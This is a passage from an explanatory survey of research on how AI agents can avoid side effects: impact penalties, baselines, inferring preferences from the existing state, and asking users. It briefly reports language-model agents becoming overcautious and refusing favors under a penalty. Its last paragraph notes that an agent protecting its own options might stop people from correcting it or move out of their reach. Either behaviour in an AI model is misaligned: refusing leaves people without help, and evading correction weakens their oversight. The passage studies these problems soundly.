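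Krakovna and colleagues built two small grid worlds to test for the first two failures, and a third in which an agent has to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner. Relative reachability and AUP succeeded in the box world with every baseline. Both interfered with the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. With the inaction baseline, most versions put the vase back on the belt. Both measures did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

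For each penalty in each world, the researchers picked the β that worked best according to the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The results therefore show what a well-tuned penalty can do, but a designer who doesn't know what the owner wants can't tune it that way.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than starting low. But with the simple penalty per object, the search would stop at route B because the robot already finishes the job there, and the owner would keep waiting to spare the cushions.

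In Turner and colleagues' five grid worlds, a version of AUP that planned ahead with a perfect model passed every test. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline and no penalty for gains in reachability, disabled the off-switch and put the vase back on the belt. They expect it would also pass with their baseline and a penalty for gains. AUP avoided side effects with only five random goals, which suggests that the same damage tends to interfere with many different goals.

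### Future tasks and the open door

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter, which is that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They reward the agent for remaining able to do so:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do it starting from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and a smaller constant before that. In the experiments, each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

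On its own, this reward encourages the agent to take the sushi from the diner, since a later task might need it. The researchers therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. In a predictable environment, Vᵢ(s) becomes the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), so the agent gains nothing by saving options that would have disappeared anyway. They prove that an agent with no task of its own can't do better in such an environment than by following this inaction baseline. The incentives then match those of relative reachability with the same baseline.

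The table gives the average number of harmful events per episode. In the last column, the agent collects two coins and can trap two boxes while doing so.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box trapped | Boxes trapped near coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

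These agents calculated the reward exactly, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the reward trapped about one box per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

The open-door example in the baseline table comes from the same paper. An agent has to leave the house, and once it opens the door, the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise penalty can count this future damage when the agent opens the door. But the agent is penalized whether or not it closes the door afterwards, and from then on the default outcome is a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

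That brings back the risk that an agent will undo its own good work. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Flo describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. Closing the door and returning the rescued vase to the belt both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. People want only the first, but a measure of distance from the baseline can't distinguish them.

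Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either. An agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. In the 2018 paper's example, an agent with the stepwise baseline could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Larger worlds and language models

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earns points for creating or removing cells of certain colors, and the researchers count damage to green patterns as side effects. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

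| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state protected the green patterns better than AUP on the second and third tasks, where little changes on its own. On the last task, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

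The penalty slowed the agent in some cases. On the third task, the AUP agent needed about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 without a penalty. On the first task, the agent stopped moving when the researchers made the penalty large enough. SafeLife counts every disturbed green pattern as harm, so its side-effect score has no equivalent of the cushions.

Language-model agents face a similar trade-off when they do each other favors. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) includes "trap" favors, which can harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favors cut the share of trap favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the rate at which agents granted favors from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters also tried automatic reports of downstream errors caused by earlier edits, and their results suggest that these reports can help agents carry out favors more safely while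 still granting them. Telling agents which change did the damage may therefore avoid some of the excess caution that a penalty causes.

### The existing state as evidence

A robot may be able to learn something about the vase before anyone mentions it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If an intact vase stands in a busy hallway, the people who live there have probably been walking around it.

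Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 1% chance of breaking it each day, and someone who does care has a 0.1% chance. The robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the person caring about the vase.

| What the robot knows | Chance the vase would survive if the owner didn't care | Chance if they did | Probability that the owner cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase has stood in the hallway for 100 days | 37% | 90% | 71% |
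| It has stood there for a year | 3% | 69% | 96% |
| It has stood for a year in a room nobody enters | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to many features at once:

1. It assumes that the person, Alice, values each state by a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of broken vases.
2. For a given set of weights θ, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to act in each possible way before the robot arrived. It expects her to choose well when the stakes are high and almost at random when they are low.
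3. It adds up the probabilities of every past τ that ends in the state the robot sees: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ).
4. It adjusts the weights to make the observed state as likely as possible, taking into account a starting belief about the weights.
5. It combines these weights with the reward for the task that Alice specified.

The researchers compared it with three other methods in small grid worlds. The table shows whether the robot did what Alice wanted.

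| Situation | Task reward only | Charge for changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase near Alice's usual path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A toy train that moves by itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples that Alice has been collecting | No | No | No | Yes |
| A train that needs a battery nobody mentioned | No | No | No | Yes |
| A vase far from Alice's path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

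The moving train shows how the method can detect indifference. The train's position kept changing, and no preference about that position would have made the observed state more likely, so the robot gave the position no weight. The robot that was penalized for changed features broke the train to keep it in place. Similarly, a cleaning robot might infer that it can move cushions that are in a different place every day.

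In the last row, Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. When the researchers no longer told the robot where Alice had started, it considered paths on which she could have broken the vase, and then avoided it. That is encouraging, but it depends on the robot considering the right ways she could have broken it. In a real house, a vase in a locked cabinet may be intact because of the lock or because the owner treasures it.

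The method cannot learn about good conditions that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people need but didn't put there. They think this limitation matters little for household robots but may matter more for more capable systems.

A robot that infers preferences from the current state can also misread why something changed. In the battery example, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the train running. The robot inferred that she wanted a working train and that she didn't want batteries, because the two preferences explain the state almost equally well. This did no harm there, but a robot with the same belief might throw away spare batteries.

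The robot also needs a good estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long, it still tends to learn what to avoid, but may conclude that someone who has picked only two apples in all that time doesn't want apples. The experiments gave the robot a complete model of how the world works and a list of relevant features, neither of which a household robot would have.

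The owner's request is evidence that they want part of the current state to change. Someone who asks a robot to clean doesn't want the dust to stay, even if it has been there for months. Shah and colleagues expect the task to conflict in this way with the inferred preferences, which usually favor the status quo. They add the two together, but suggest that a robot could ask the owner about a conflict.

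### The same assumption in a definition of catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a broader form of this assumption. They define how bad an AI agent's performance V is with two reference values. The baseline value V₀ is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V₁ is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world whose state is random at every moment. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

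V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀

A robot that breaks a vase falls just below the baseline, which is harmful but hardly catastrophic, while an agent that undoes everything people have built falls close to V₁.

The definition makes sense only if V₀ is higher than V₁. Marklund and colleagues cite Shah's work for one reason to expect this, which is that people have already improved their surroundings, and add that people will keep improving them. They also explain that oxygen suits human needs because humans evolved on a planet that had it. A good condition counts toward the baseline value even if nobody arranged it, so this definition covers the case that defeats Shah's algorithm.

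In their grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Roughly 4.1 of the difference comes from the good starting state and 3.7 from later human activity. But the researchers chose a starting state that tends to be near the best state and had people move towards the best state, so the example only illustrates the assumption. They acknowledge that the baseline value can fall below the orthogonal value in contrived examples, for instance if people start near the worst state and make things worse.

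The two papers also rely on the assumption to different degrees. Marklund and colleagues need only the world as a whole to be better, on average, than an unrelated one. A cleaning robot has to know whether this particular vase and these cushions matter to anyone, and a world can be good on average even if much of what is in it matters to no one.

### Asking what the robot may change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) lets the robot ask the user which features it may change. The robot sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about, which it leaves alone until it learns more. In the living room, it would take route B unless it got permission for a faster route.

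The robot first works out which questions could affect its plan. In the researchers' example, it has to reach a switch in an environment with a carpet, three boxes and three doors, one of which is already open. The robot finds the best route assuming it may change every unknown feature. It then forbids the changes that route makes, finds the next best route, and repeats the process. It never asks about one box and one door, because none of these routes affects them.

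If it can ask only about a few features, the robot chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Regret here is how much better another question could have turned out. Suppose the cleaning robot treats the six cushions as one feature and can ask about one feature:

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The cushions | They must stay, but it could have broken the vase and taken route C | 14 − 9 = 5 minutes |
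| The vase | It must stay whole, but the robot could have moved the cushions and taken route A | 14 − 10 = 4 minutes |

The robot therefore asks whether it may break the vase. The question is safe but nearly useless, because almost every owner will say no. If 90% of owners don't mind about the cushions and 2% don't mind about the vase, asking about the cushions saves 3.6 minutes on average, and asking about the vase saves 0.1. The rule ignores these probabilities because it is based only on the worst case. Zhang and colleagues also tested choosing questions by expected regret, using a model of how likely the user is to agree. That method would suit this robot better.

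In 1,500 simulated trials with carpets placed at random, the algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search in much less time. It did better than a greedy method when there were many relevant features to choose from. These tests measured the quality of the questions and assumed users answer correctly, but a real owner might approve moving "the boxes" without remembering that one contains glasses.

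Permission can also be conditional, as when an owner lets the robot open a door if it closes the door afterwards. The researchers extend their method to such cases, but the method still records only what is allowed, not how much each change matters. A robot therefore can't make a slightly inconvenient change in exchange for a very large benefit.

Sometimes no route is safe without permission. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, has the robot try to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, while asking as few questions as possible on average. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) proposes both learning from user feedback and having people change the robot's surroundings instead of its instructions. For example, an owner can put the vase on a high shelf instead of explaining what it is worth.

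### When the owner will explain later

A robot that can't ask now may still learn what the owner wants before the job is over. Suppose it finds an old box in the hallway. There is a 70% chance the owner wants it gone and a 30% chance they want to keep it, and either mistake would be as bad for them as losing 20 minutes. If the owner will never say which they prefer, the robot should throw the box away, for an expected loss of 6 minutes instead of 14. If the owner will be home tonight and leaving the box until then causes only 2 minutes of inconvenience, the robot should wait.

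Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general version of this. The agent doesn't know the true objective, but has a probability distribution over what it could be. At each step there is a fixed chance p that a person reveals it. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V(s)]

E[R(s)] is the average reward in state s over the possible objectives. E[V(s)] is the average of how well the agent could do from s once it knew which objective was right. The agent also has to discount future rewards by an extra factor of 1 − p per step. If the person is unlikely to say anything for a long time, the E[R(s)] term dominates and the agent should act on its best guess.

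The theorem justifies penalizing lost options without assuming that every change is bad. The future-task method is approximately a special case in which the agent considers every goal state equally likely. But the right amount of caution depends on which objectives are plausible. If a robot thinks its owner is as likely to want a vase in pieces as whole, its only reason to protect the vase is that it can still break it later. If the robot knows that most owners want their vases whole, it has a much stronger reason, and that knowledge has to come from people.

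The proof also assumes that the person will reveal the objective whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues point out that in a house or a factory, an agent that tries to keep its own options open might stop people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it easily.
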